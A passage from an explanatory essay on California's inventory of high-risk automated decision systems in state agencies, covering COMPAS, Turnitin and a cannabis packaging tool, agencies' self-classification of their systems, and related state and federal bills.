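The COMPAS entry shows how little an agency can offer as research. In both fields, the corrections department cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The department's own summary describes the report as being about the need to validate such tools and train staff, "rather than a direct comparison of specific tools". The department also names another score as an alternative, but that score isn't an alternative because the department already uses it alongside COMPAS as a "second opinion".

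State regulations require the other score, so the department lists having staff calculate it by hand as the alternative to the software. The software is surely faster, but this comparison does not show whether the formula predicts reoffending better than an experienced officer. That matters to prisoners because the department bars anyone with the highest score from its community re-entry programmes. The University of California, Irvine, has usefully revalidated the automated scoring, but the entry mentions no comparison with officers' judgement.

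The university was more candid about Turnitin, reporting that outside studies had found false positives, especially in work by non-native English speakers. The research clause worked as intended here, by putting unfavourable evidence in front of legislators. The university still uses the tool, as the law allows, and did not report how often instructors wrongly accuse students when they rely on their own reading.

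Only the Department of Cannabis Control reported testing its tool against its staff. It ran hundreds of packaging images through the tool, compared the output with its inspectors' conclusions, and found "very comparable results". It listed this test under accuracy metrics, but wrote in the research field that it had done no research apart from looking at products on the market. It published no figures, so readers can't tell how much the agreement means. If inspectors object to few packages, even a tool that approves every package will usually agree with them. The department did attempt the third strength of requirement for a tool that judges packaging, but the entries for tools that affect parole and unemployment benefits report no similar test.

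No field in the inventory covers the failings of the process being replaced. A proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would require a company introducing an automated system for an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan, to evaluate its earlier way of making that decision. The evaluation would include "a description of the baseline process being enhanced or replaced" and any known harm to consumers from it. The bill would apply to businesses that the Federal Trade Commission regulates and that exceed certain thresholds of size or data, and the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025), the sponsor of the House version, describes it as a duty on large companies. It is not a procurement rule, and a government agency buying a tool would have no duties under it. Companies would have to evaluate the old process only "to the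 extent possible", and the list of contents for their reports to the commission omits it, so outsiders would rarely see the comparison. Both versions were still in committee in August 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiScan, and they will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Who applies the definition

The legal definition of a high-risk system was the same in both California surveys. The corrections department answered "no" in the first and listed three systems, including COMPAS, in the second because it had changed how it applied the definition to its own systems.

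In California, the duty to compare applies only if the agency that runs a system decides that it meets the definition of high-risk. If the agency decides that it doesn't, it need not describe alternatives, report research or attend an interview. Copeland and Glaberson point out in their CalMatters commentary that the law provides no way to verify the agency's decision and no penalty for a wrong one.

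*California Admits Using High-Risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the technology department attributes the longer list to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. But the department describes interviewing only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Of the ten that initially did, six withdrew their entries after reviewing the definition, and the department agreed with all six. Such interviews can lead to the removal of a system that doesn't belong on the list, but they can't reveal an unreported system at the other 165 agencies. This is the selective labels problem again, since the department checks only the cases that agencies have already flagged.

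Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, including those of a cybersecurity service and two traffic research tools. The department also published each agency's reasons, which is more than federal agencies usually did when they relabelled their tools. But some of the reasoning could cause problems in harder cases. The transport agency wrote that one of its traffic tools does not "substantially assist" human decisions, but "substantially" isn't in the statute. The technology department asks agencies whether a system's output led to an immediate decision or fed into "a more comprehensive review process". An agency could take this to mean that a score is exempt if an official also considers other evidence. That reading would add the federal "principal basis" test to a law that doesn't contain it.

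Letting agencies classify their own systems has a practical advantage, because they know how they use them. Porat told CalMatters that even where an agency has a contract for a product, the technology department doesn't know whether or how the agency uses it. The California Science Center, for example, withdrew a camera system after confirming that it had switched off the automated features, which an outsider could not have learned from the contract. But agencies don't also have to decide which systems are high-risk. They could list every system that produces a score or recommendation about people, and the technology department could then decide which ones need a full entry.

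Copeland and Glaberson name two systems they think are still missing from the inventory. One assesses how much home care disabled people receive, and has led to cuts in that care. The other predicts the health risks of people covered by Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and whether they use too few services. The statute names health care, so both agencies should at least have to explain why their systems don't count.

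The two researchers go further and argue that transparency laws are the wrong approach, because such laws accept that agencies will use these systems and then build a bureaucracy around them. The first inventory supports their criticism of self-reporting. It is weaker evidence against disclosure itself, since the second inventory gave critics information they could use. Anyone can now read that the corrections department's research on COMPAS does not compare the tool with any alternative. Banning a tool would not show whether the process it replaced was any better, either.

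Legislators have also tried to change the definition of a high-risk system. The state's list of significant decisions does not mention public benefits, although the word "including" shows that the list is not complete. SB 420, a bill on automated decisions by companies and public bodies, would have added "an essential government service", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025). With that wording, an agency that pays unemployment benefits would find it hard to report that it has no high-risk systems.

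According to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have exempted systems that only verify eligibility for social services, provided that the software could approve people on its own but a person reviewed every negative result. Agencies would not have had to list any alternatives to these systems. Canada's immigration tools work similarly, and applicants whom the software does not approve can still be disadvantaged by a longer wait.

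Legislators later replaced the whole text of SB 719 with rules on internet-connected cars, and the bill became law in that form in June 2026. The final law includes neither the exemption nor the extension to 2032, so the duty to report the inventory still ends on January 1, 2029.
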